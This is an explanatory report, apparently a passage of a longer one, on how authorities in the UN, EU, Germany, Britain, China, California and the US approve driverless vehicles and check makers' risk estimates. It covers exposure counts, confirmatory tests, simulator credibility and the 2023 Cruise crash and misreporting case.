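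The operating manual must also include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD while the system is in use. For example, if a car park's owner opens a playground next to the exit, someone should consider the effect before the cars continue to use that exit. The amendment does not require an estimate of how many more children the cars will meet.

### The two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum of vehicle regulators approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules are two instruments with nearly the same technical content but different legal force. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan and the members of the EU. It binds the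 countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to put it into national law.

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted and enter into force six months after that, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The global regulation has no common starting date. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, expect Canada to update its own standards in the coming years.

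Both instruments require a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. The maker has to show this in a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes its main elements:

- The maker describes the ODD, including its geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.
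- The maker identifies hazards, reduces them, and argues that the residual risk is not unreasonable.
- Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the maker must show that the simulator is credible.
- After release, the maker monitors the vehicles and uses what it learns to update the hazard analysis.

Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. Some of its requirements are absolute, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this would set a limit of zero, and no amount of testing could show that a system meets it. The last changes before the vote were largely editorial, apart from some to data recording and to what a vehicle does when it can't continue, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum.

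The draft therefore addresses exposure indirectly. The maker must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, and how often a situation occurs affects whether it is foreseeable. But the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that the draft doesn't explain how to quantify foreseeability or how many scenarios are enough.

The objection is reasonable because the choice of threshold makes a large difference. In de Gelder and Op den Camp's study of cut-ins, making the threshold ten times as strict lowered the smallest foreseeable gap from about 3 metres to less than 1 metre. Under the UN rules, two makers could choose different thresholds and both describe their scenarios as complete.

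A proposal for the official guidance would have given exposure a clearer role after release. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from the engineering society SAE, suggested that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity within the declared ODD make it one. Under that wording, a car that misjudges flooded roads might be acceptable in a dry city but not in one with frequent flash floods. To use this argument, the maker would have to know how often each city's roads flood.

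Mutual recognition of approvals adds another difficulty, because the officials who examine a safety case may work in a different country from the one where the vehicle will drive. When Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities also apply to those that receive an approval from abroad, the British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

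### When a new area needs new evidence

A maker who has approval for one area will usually want to expand. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked for a process that doesn't require full recertification for every small change to the ODD. This would save effort when a service adds a few similar streets, but small additions can accumulate. As Waymo's San Francisco service spread beyond its first district, human drivers' crash rate on the streets it used rose from below the city average to well above it.

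Draft guidance on the UN rules addressed this problem with a test of whether the new area brings "no new behaviours or traffic flows". *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, proposed adding traffic density and types of "dynamic element", such as trams or horses.

Adding density to the test matters because density affects how often a vehicle meets dangerous conditions. Suppose a robotaxi service expands from a quiet district into a busy one that has the same kinds of road, vehicle and pedestrian, but where cars cut in five times as often. Under the original wording, the maker could argue that its evidence from the quiet district still applies, but that argument would be much harder to make with density in the test.

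Even the longer test would miss some changes. Children may run into the road 20 times as often in a district with a large school as in one without, although the two districts have the same traffic density and children are already on the list of road users. Checking whether any important dangerous condition had become more frequent by more than a set factor would catch this, but the maker would need to count those conditions in both districts.

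The regulators' working party sent the guidance document to the UN forum for its November 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The document is meant to help authorities and makers apply the rules consistently. In September the UK identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific assessment provision, so a maker can't tell from the regulation how an authority will judge its evidence on those points.

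### Germany, Britain and China

Approval of a vehicle type doesn't determine where those vehicles may drive. The EU regulation leaves member states free to regulate how driverless vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport services, and doesn't require them to define areas or routes in advance.

Germany uses this freedom to make two decisions. The federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and a state authority approves the area where it will operate. The second decision concerns whether the vehicle can handle those particular roads, so it is the natural point to examine local exposure. German law doesn't set a maximum probability of harm for approving an area. A state authority could ask how often trams cross the route or where schoolchildren cross the road, but it has no common scale for comparing the answers with another town's.

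Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. A vehicle that is safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful and competent one would probably make the roads safer, but it would fail the first aim. An authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances a vehicle may drive itself, but the Act sets no crash rate that the vehicle must meet. In *UN automated driving regulation*, the law firm Shoosmiths expects international standards to shape Britain's technical requirements, with the Act providing domestic control.

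China's new national rules are due to take effect in July 2027. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the rules build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's *ADS* (2026). The global draft requires a safety case for a defined operational design domain (ODD) but no numerical estimate of risk.

### California and the US federal government

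California approves driverless services in stages. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission. The applicant must describe the operational design domain (ODD), and the state can limit a permit to particular areas, speeds and weather.

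The state's newer rules also require at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy lorries. This ensures some experience on real roads, but it is weak evidence of a low crash rate. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 60 per million miles. Human drivers had about 8 police-reported crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets that Waymo used. A car that crashed three times as often would have a 30% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash.

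The mileage is more useful for measuring how often the vehicle meets a dangerous condition. A condition that arises once per 1,000 miles would appear about 50 times in 50,000 miles, enough to estimate its frequency to within about 30% if the miles cover the streets and hours of the planned service. The company doesn't have to report such counts to meet the minimum.

The federal government requires less before release. Makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving in force in May 2026. The existing standards mostly concern physical equipment. *Technical Translation Research* (2025), from the regulator NHTSA, reviews how 81 of them apply to unconventional vehicles, including self-driving ones.

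According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with chapters on safety cases and testing, and will accept comments until at least 31 July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, now before Congress, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

The global UN regulation won't change American law by itself. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each participating country is expected to start a process for incorporating it, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its regulations. One reason is that federal safety standards must be objective, while a safety case relies on judgement.

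### The regimes compared

| Regime | Must the maker give a probability? | Is the assessment specific to the place? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | It must set acceptance criteria; 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is a suggestion | Yes, for the ODD, which may be large | Safety documents, audit, scenario tests, simulation, support for assumptions |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (expected January 2027) | No set figure | Yes, for the ODD | Safety case; simulation, track and road tests |
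| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | No set figure | Yes, for the ODD | The same, once a country adopts it |
| China (July 2027) | No set figure in the UN draft it builds on | ODD in the UN draft | UN approach with more detailed provisions |
| Germany | No set figure | Yes, a state authority approves the area | Vehicle approval and suitability of the area |
| Britain | No set figure | Yes, the authorisation specifies locations and circumstances | Evidence that the vehicle meets the safety principles |
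| California | No | Yes, permits can limit area and conditions | ODD description, test results, minimum mileage |
| US federal law | No | No | Self-certification to general vehicle standards |

### Should the law set a numerical limit?

A requirement to match a competent and careful driver is hard to test, because crash records don't list such drivers separately. This also makes a maker's claim to meet the requirement hard to disprove. With a limit such as 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, an authority could compare two makers' claims and later check them against what happened. The probabilistic proofs of He and colleagues and the pass-or-fail test of Myers and Saigol both depend on such a figure.

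Consumer Reports' (2026) comments to NHTSA support part of this argument. The organisation wrote that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It wants independent assessment, so that safety cases don't become "unreviewed self-attestations", and reports from companies on miles driven as well as crashes. But it did not propose a maximum probability of harm.

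Carmakers agree that the human benchmark is too vague, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that a benchmark nobody can yet measure should not become law. It quoted NHTSA's statement that the data and methods for such performance standards "do not yet exist". The Alliance would use the absence of unreasonable risk as the standard until researchers develop measurable criteria for particular scenarios. This is a weak substitute, since "unreasonable" is no easier to measure than "careful". The Alliance also opposes a government review of safety cases before release, so under its proposal the maker would largely decide what is reasonable.

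The better objection to a numerical limit is that the estimate may look far more precise than it is. When de Gelder and colleagues changed only the statistical method for modelling cut-ins, the estimated collision probability changed about fortyfold. A vehicle's estimate could be a quarter of the EU's indicative figure by one method and ten times that figure by the other. An authority that saw only the lower result would have no reason to reject it. A strict limit also encourages the maker to choose the method that produces the lower number.

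Those who favour numerical estimates can reply that leaving them out of a safety case makes the uncertainty harder to see without reducing it. A maker who writes that dangerous cut-ins are "rare" has also estimated their frequency, but gives no figure that anyone can check. This reply is convincing if the maker must report the uncertainty interval, data and method along with the estimate, but it doesn't justify a limit that the maker can meet with a single best guess.

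Driverless vehicles could also meet a limit on total deaths while shifting risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a town cause 10 deaths a year, 7 among people in vehicles and 3 among pedestrians. If driverless vehicles halved the deaths in vehicles and doubled those among pedestrians, the total would fall to 9.5. They would still meet the EU's definition, which concerns overall risk. The *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), from the Center for Auto Safety, an American campaign group, warns that either the severity of a hazard or its likelihood may make a risk unacceptable. Its yes-or-no questions cover the safety case, an independent audit and the ODD, but set no limit on total risk. Separate limits for pedestrians and occupants would address the shift, but each would be harder to verify because it would rest on fewer deaths.

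The critics' case against using deaths per hour as a test before release is stronger than their case against requiring numbers for exposure. A maker can't observe enough hours before release to verify a claimed death rate, but it can check some forecasts of exposure. Suppose a company forecasts that its cars will meet one stopped school bus per 2,000 miles. A hundred cars with safety drivers, each driving 100 miles a day, would meet about 100 such buses in 20 school days, enough to check the forecast to within about 20% before any car drives without a human. The same fleet would take nearly three years, on average, to meet a condition that arises once in ten million miles.

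## How can an authority check the estimate and enforce limits before release?

An authority can check some parts of a hazard estimate with a few days' work but has to take other parts largely on trust. Suppose a company applies to run 100 driverless taxis in one city. It claims that sharp cut-ins will cause at most one collision per million trips. A cut-in counts as sharp if, at the moment the other car enters the lane, the two cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds. The company calculates as follows:

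1. In 200,000 miles of supervised driving, its software counted 400 sharp cut-ins. That is one per 500 miles, or one per 100 trips of five miles.
2. In the simulator, the taxi collided in 100 of 2 million sharp cut-ins, or one in 20,000.
3. Multiplying these gives one collision per 2 million trips. The company doubles the rate to allow for errors.

### Following the estimate through a review

| Step | What an assessor can check | What remains a matter of trust |
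|---|---|---|
| Definition of the deployment | Whether the streets, hours, weather and software version in the application match those in the evidence | That the company will keep to them |
| Source data | Random stretches of the raw recordings, viewed by hand | That the company handed over all its recordings |
| Exposure model | The rate and its interval, recalculated from the counts; a camera at a few junctions | That next year's traffic will resemble the traffic in the logs |
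| Failure tests | A sample of cases on a track, with new speeds and gaps | The failure rate itself, which is too low for a track to measure |
| Simulator | Stored runs, repeated; some of them compared with the track | That agreement in ordinary cases extends to rare collisions |
| Final bound | The arithmetic and the reason for each margin | That no important dangerous condition is missing |

Checking the counts takes little effort. Suppose the company's software classed another 20,000 lane changes as harmless. If 2% of them were in fact sharp cut-ins, the true exposure would be double the claimed figure. An assessor who watched recordings of 300 of these lane changes, picked at random, would expect to find six sharp cut-ins and would have only a 0.2% chance of finding none.

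The doubling in the last step is much harder to check. Suppose the company also staged 60 sharp cut-ins on a track and the taxi avoided a collision every time. By the rule of three, its real failure rate could still be as high as 5%, about 1,000 times the simulated one. The track results can't justify the doubling, so the assessor has to decide how much to trust the simulator.

### Audits, spot checks and confirmatory tests

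The European Commission's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles gives approval authorities several tools for such a review. One is an audit of the maker's safety management system, meaning its procedures for designing and testing the vehicle and for tracking and fixing failures. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check the system at any time, and must withdraw the certificate if it finds major problems that the maker doesn't address immediately.

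An auditor can learn a good deal by choosing ten failures from the test logs and asking what the engineers did about each. But an audit of procedures can't show that the estimate is right, because a well-run company can still misjudge how often cars cut in.

The authority must also make spot checks to establish whether the safety argument is logical, whether the engineers built what the documents describe, and whether the tests covered enough scenarios. Besides the overall comparison with human drivers, the maker has to show that the vehicle is no riskier than a human driver in each safety-relevant scenario. So the taxi company couldn't excuse extra cut-in collisions by pointing to fewer rear-end ones.

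The authority or its testing body then carries out or witnesses confirmatory tests on a track and on real roads. Some of these tests involve deliberately induced faults. The regulation lists a minimum set of scenarios, but the authority chooses the speeds, distances and targets and may add scenarios. The authority can't approve a vehicle based on simulation alone.

According to UNECE's *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN forum that the UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. How assessors should choose confirmatory tests was still under discussion in April 2026. The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) would let assessors start from the claims in the safety case and test inside the operational design domain (ODD),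 at its edge or outside it, in simulation if they wish. SAE's *Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026) would let them point out situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence, request more tests, and vary the conditions to see whether the original results were representative.

### What 50 passed tests can establish

Suppose another company claims that its taxi would hit a pedestrian who steps into the road in only one encounter in a million. The authority stages 50 such encounters. If the true failure probability is *p*, the chance of passing all *n* tests is

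$$P(\text{pass all})=(1-p)^n$$

| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 50 tests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 61% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.5% |

A taxi that is 1,000 times as dangerous as the company claims would almost certainly pass too. Confirming the claim with 95% confidence would take 3 million passed tests, or about 800 years at ten tests a day.

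A failure is far more informative than a pass. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the company's claim is true and thinks the failure rate is one in 100 if it is false. Fifty passes would raise that confidence only to 94%. A single failure would reduce it to about 0.1%, because a taxi as good as the company claims would have only a one in 20,000 chance of failing any of the 50 tests.

Assessors can make the tests more revealing by choosing difficult cases, but the company might then dismiss a failure by saying the case was unrealistically hard. To prevent this, the authority can ask the company to predict each test's result beforehand. If the company predicts that the taxi will stop in time and it doesn't, the model behind the estimate is wrong, however rare the case is.

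Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also conclude that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence. In established safety engineering, they explain, the rest comes from a nearly complete understanding of how a system works. They consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, so they would rely on simpler, conventionally engineered components to guard the learned ones. Where a guard itself needs machine learning to detect other cars, they suggest using several different detection methods so that an authority doesn't have to trust any one of them as much.

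### Judging whether a simulator is credible

Most of the evidence for a low failure rate comes from a simulator. The EU regulation asks about five of its properties: what it can do, how accurate it is, whether its code and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and the ODD. The maker answers in a handbook, which includes this work:

1. The maker checks the program for errors in logic and arithmetic, for instance by giving it problems with known solutions.
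2. It varies the inputs to find out which matter most. If a 10% change in tyre grip doubled the number of collisions, the maker would have to measure grip with great care.
3. It compares simulated and real runs, using measures such as position, speed and the moment the brakes come on.
4. It works out how uncertain the inputs and the model make the results, and adds a safety margin where necessary.

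In the cut-in example, this last piece of work should have produced the margin of two. If the company can't show how it derived that margin from the uncertainties, the assessor should treat the margin as a guess.

The maker must keep every simulator version that produced evidence for approval, and must be able to repeat a random run exactly. An assessor could therefore pick 200 of the 2 million cut-ins and have the maker run them again. Matching results would show that the figures came from that simulator, but not that the simulator is realistic. The authority may carry out its own physical tests to check that.

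The main weakness is that the maker decides how closely simulation and reality must agree, although it has to justify the choice. A simulation can match real braking times, for example, and still produce an unrealistic number of crashes.

Under the UN rules, makers are similarly asked to show that their track and road tests are credible, as well as their simulations, according to Connected Automated Driving, a European information site. UNECE's *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) added a requirement to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Regulators are also considering simulation as an alternative to physical tests in other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists issues they have yet to settle, including assessors' qualifications and the size of safety margins.

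### How an estimate can mislead

An applicant can make an estimate look better without stating anything false. The taxi company might add 300,000 miles of motorway driving, with 100 sharp cut-ins, to its city data. The rate would fall from one per 500 miles to one per 1,000, although the city streets would be no safer. A company that makes long trips could also make its collision rate look better by reporting it per mile instead of per trip. The authority can prevent both by fixing the unit and the definition of each dangerous condition before the company collects its data. It should also ask for the counts and the miles separately for each type of road.

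Leaving a danger outside the ODD is harder to deal with, because a careful company may be right to do so. Suppose the taxi company excludes heavy rain from the ODD and leaves collisions in heavy rain out of its estimate. If heavy rain starts unexpectedly during one trip in 500, the taxi must find somewhere to stop in the rain on 2,000 of every million trips. If one in 1,000 of those stops ends in a collision, rain causes two collisions per million trips, twice the limit claimed for cut-ins. The estimate should therefore include what happens when a vehicle leaves its ODD, and the authority should test it. Under the EU regulation, the maker must also report any operation outside the ODD within a month, so the authority can check how often it actually happens.

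When test cases are published, a company can train its software on them until it passes. The EU regulation, for example, specifies that a dummy pedestrian will cross at 5 km/h and a dummy cyclist at 15 km/h. An assessor can check for such training by running equally difficult cases that the company hasn't seen. Suppose the taxi passes all 60 published cases but fails 6 of 60 new ones. If training on the published cases had made no difference, all six failures would be among the new cases only about 1.4% of the time. The company sees each new case when the authority runs it, so an undisclosed test works only once, and the authority needs a large stock of cases or a way to generate them.

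A company may also leave out data. Suppose the taxis drove 240,000 miles, and the company dropped 40,000 of them because engineers were adjusting a sensor. If those miles were mostly in the rush hour and included 200 sharp cut-ins, the true rate is one cut-in per 400 miles instead of one per 500. An assessor could find the gap with little effort by comparing the vehicles' odometers with the logged mileage, and could then ask for the missing recordings.

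The best way to check the choice of statistical method is for another team to make its own estimate from the raw recordings, without seeing the company's estimate. This would reveal disagreements like the fortyfold one between two methods for modelling cut-ins.

### Who pays the assessor, and what stays secret

In Europe, a private testing firm often does much of the technical work for the authority, and the vehicle maker pays the firm's fees. A firm that fails too many vehicles may lose customers. The authority can weaken this incentive to pass vehicles by choosing the firm itself and collecting the fee from the maker. It can also occasionally send the same application to two firms and compare their findings.

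Consumer Reports suggested that NHTSA secure independent assessment by either directing evaluations itself or requiring an independent expert to verify each system. The assessor's expertise matters as much as its independence. The EU regulation requires assessors to know ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers failures that occur without a fault, but it doesn't mention statistics. An assessor could be fully qualified under the regulation and still not notice that 60 track tests are too few to support a failure rate of one in 20,000.

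Trade secrecy limits who can repeat the work. Under the EU regulation, the maker keeps its detailed hazard analysis and validation results, and the authority may inspect them, for example at the maker's offices. Strawn and Sokol (2023), in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots*, note that regulators still have to find a balance between explaining how a system reasons and protecting trade secrets. They recommend audits that don't require design details. The University of Michigan group, for example, tested Autoware without access to its code.

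Exposure figures, such as the number of sharp cut-ins per 1,000 miles on a street, need less secrecy than software because they reveal little about how a taxi's program works. If companies published them, rivals, city officials and university researchers could compare them with their own. Published audits would also be more useful if they stated who paid for them, what the auditors were allowed to see and which figures the auditors recalculated. Readers cannot check an estimate using a report that says only that the company follows good procedures.

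### Limits an authority can enforce

An authority that doubts an estimate can refuse the application, leaving the company to produce better evidence, or grant a permit with limits. Strawn and Sokol distinguish licensing from a "sandbox". In licensing, an agency assesses a product against set standards before anyone uses it. A sandbox lets a company operate, under supervision, something the rules might otherwise ban. A permit that expands in stages combines the two.

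Limits on area, hours and weather reduce the risk of each trip. If two junctions account for half the sharp cut-ins, keeping the taxis away from them should halve the expected collisions. A limit on fleet size leaves the risk per trip unchanged but reduces the damage if the estimate is wrong. At 20 trips a day each, 100 taxis would have about 0.7 cut-in collisions a year at the claimed limit, and about 7 if the true rate were ten times higher. At that higher rate, 1,500 taxis would have 110 a year.

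A technical lock can enforce some of these limits. The EU regulation requires a vehicle to detect the limits of its ODD, including those on rain, fog, light and area, and to stop safely when it reaches one. An assessor can easily test a lock on area or hours with a map and a clock. A lock on heavy rain depends on how well the vehicle measures rain, so the assessor should compare the times the fleet stopped with local weather station records. The regulation also requires vehicles to record the time, position and software version whenever the system switches on or off. Inspectors can use these records to check the hours of operation, but not the whole route of every trip.

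A software update can make an earlier review invalid. The EU regulation gives approved software an identification number and requires the maker to report changes to the sensors for further assessment. Repeating every track test after a minor update would be excessive, but simulations are easy to repeat. The authority could require the company to rerun all the simulations, every case that an earlier version failed, and some undisclosed track tests. It could also limit the new version to a few taxis at first. Ten taxis driving 100 miles a day would meet about 28 sharp cut-ins in a fortnight, enough to reveal a serious fault but not a small increase in the failure rate.

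### What a first stage of 100 taxis could establish

Suppose the authority lets the 100 taxis operate for 100 days. Each drives 100 miles in ten hours every day, so together they cover a million miles in 100,000 hours and complete 200,000 trips.

| Question | Expected number of events | What the stage could establish |
|---|---|---|
| How often do sharp cut-ins occur? | 2,000 | The rate to within about 4%, for that season |
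| Do cut-ins cause at most one collision per million trips? | At most 0.2 | Two or more collisions would be strong evidence against the claim; none would show only that the rate is below 15 per million |
| Are injury crashes rarer than with human drivers? | 6.7 at the human rate in San Francisco, 2.0 in Phoenix | Possibly in San Francisco, but not in Phoenix |
| Do the taxis cause at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour? | At most 0.01 | Almost nothing; no deaths would show only that the rate is below 300 times this limit |
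| Is there an unknown danger that arises once in 50 million miles? | 0.02 | Almost nothing; there is a 98% chance that it won't appear |

The stage is therefore an excellent check on exposure and a reasonable check for large errors. If the true cut-in collision rate were ten times the claimed limit, the chance of seeing at least two collisions would be 59%.

The authority should set the conditions for expansion before the stage begins, because afterwards the company may find a reason to discount each crash. In San Francisco, it might allow expansion if the fleet has no more than two injury crashes in the million miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 4% chance of meeting this condition, while a fleet with Waymo's injury rate there would have a 97% chance.

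The same rule would not work in Phoenix, where human drivers have fewer injury crashes. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have a 14% chance of finishing the stage without an injury crash. To keep the chance of wrongly approving such a fleet below 5%, the authority could require four million miles with no more than three injury crashes. A fleet with Waymo's Phoenix rate would then pass about 81% of the time. The mileage required for a stage should therefore vary with the local human crash rate.

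### The Cruise case

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its permits in 2023 after California officials found that it had withheld information about a crash. The state had been issuing permits in stages. Cruise's first permit for commercial driverless service, in 2021, covered parts of San Francisco at night, at up to 30 mph. KQED, a local broadcaster, reported that the Public Utilities Commission authorised Cruise and Waymo to operate driverless vehicles in the city in August 2023. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements first and expand the services in steps, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023). Later that month, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet.

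On 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a woman crossing near Market and Fifth streets and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to prosecutors, the car ran over her and stopped, but it didn't detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (Local News Matters, 2024).

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The California DMV said in its order suspending driverless testing that Cruise failed to disclose the pullover manoeuvre, which had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. The DMV learned of the manoeuvre from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. It wrote that Cruise's omission hindered its ability to evaluate the cars' safety.

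The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), dated 24 October, also immediately suspended the permit for commercial service, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) added that a suspension has no set length. Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* that Cruise then stopped its driverless cars everywhere.

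Cruise had also left the dragging out of its report to NHTSA, as Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* describes. Three authorities imposed penalties in 2024:

- The Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500.
- NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million.
- Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record in order to influence an investigation. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company admitted this and agreed to pay $500,000.

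The prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years (Claims Journal, 2024). In return, Cruise must cooperate with investigations and file annual reports, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. The prosecutors gave Cruise credit for promptly investigating its own conduct. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which carried out that investigation, found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video at several meetings but had internet problems, and that they hadn't pointed out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Robotaxi companies rarely publish detailed outside reviews. Cruise published this one, but had commissioned it only after losing its permits.

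Even after a serious and visible crash, officials depended on recordings the company controlled. A false exposure count would be much harder to notice, because no injury or police report would prompt questions. The authority should therefore receive the complete recording of any serious crash directly, instead of a selection the company presents at a meeting.

The crash also shows that confirmatory tests can miss a serious fault. Pulling over after a collision is usually good behaviour, and the EU regulation requires a vehicle to aim for a safe stopping place after an accident. A tester who staged an ordinary collision would probably have passed the Cruise car, because finding the fault required a test with a person under the car.

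In its recall filing in November 2023, Cruise estimated that, without a software fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a first stage of a million miles would have had a 1% to 10% chance of revealing the problem.

### Duties of candour, recalls and insurance

An authority can't inspect everything, so the law has to give companies a reason to be honest. A duty of candour requires a company to answer questions truthfully and to volunteer unfavourable facts. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or to give false information about safety. California's rules let the DMV suspend a permit for misrepresentation.

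The threat of losing the permit probably matters more than the fines. Cruise's penalties came to about $2.1 million, which was small for a company that had received billions of dollars from General Motors. Losing the permit ended Cruise's service in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Recalls, such as Cruise's recall of 950 cars, are the main federal safeguard in the United States, because makers there certify their own vehicles. A recall comes too late to prevent the first injury, but it can help the authority judge the company's next application. If a company predicted one failure in a billion miles and later recalled its cars because the failure happened once in 10 million, the authority has good reason to demand wider margins in future.

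An insurer offers another opinion on the estimate and loses money if that opinion is wrong. Suppose an average cut-in collision costs $100,000. An insurer that believed the taxi company's figure of one per million trips would need about 10 cents per trip to cover the claims. If it asked for a dollar per trip, the authority should find out why. The insurer might have better data, or it might be charging for uncertainty, since it has no local record either.

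Insurance is a weaker check when the policy caps what the insurer pays, because harm above the cap doesn't affect the premium. California requires driverless car companies to show that they can cover $5 million in damages, but it allows them to insure themselves. If a company does this, no outside insurer assesses its estimate.
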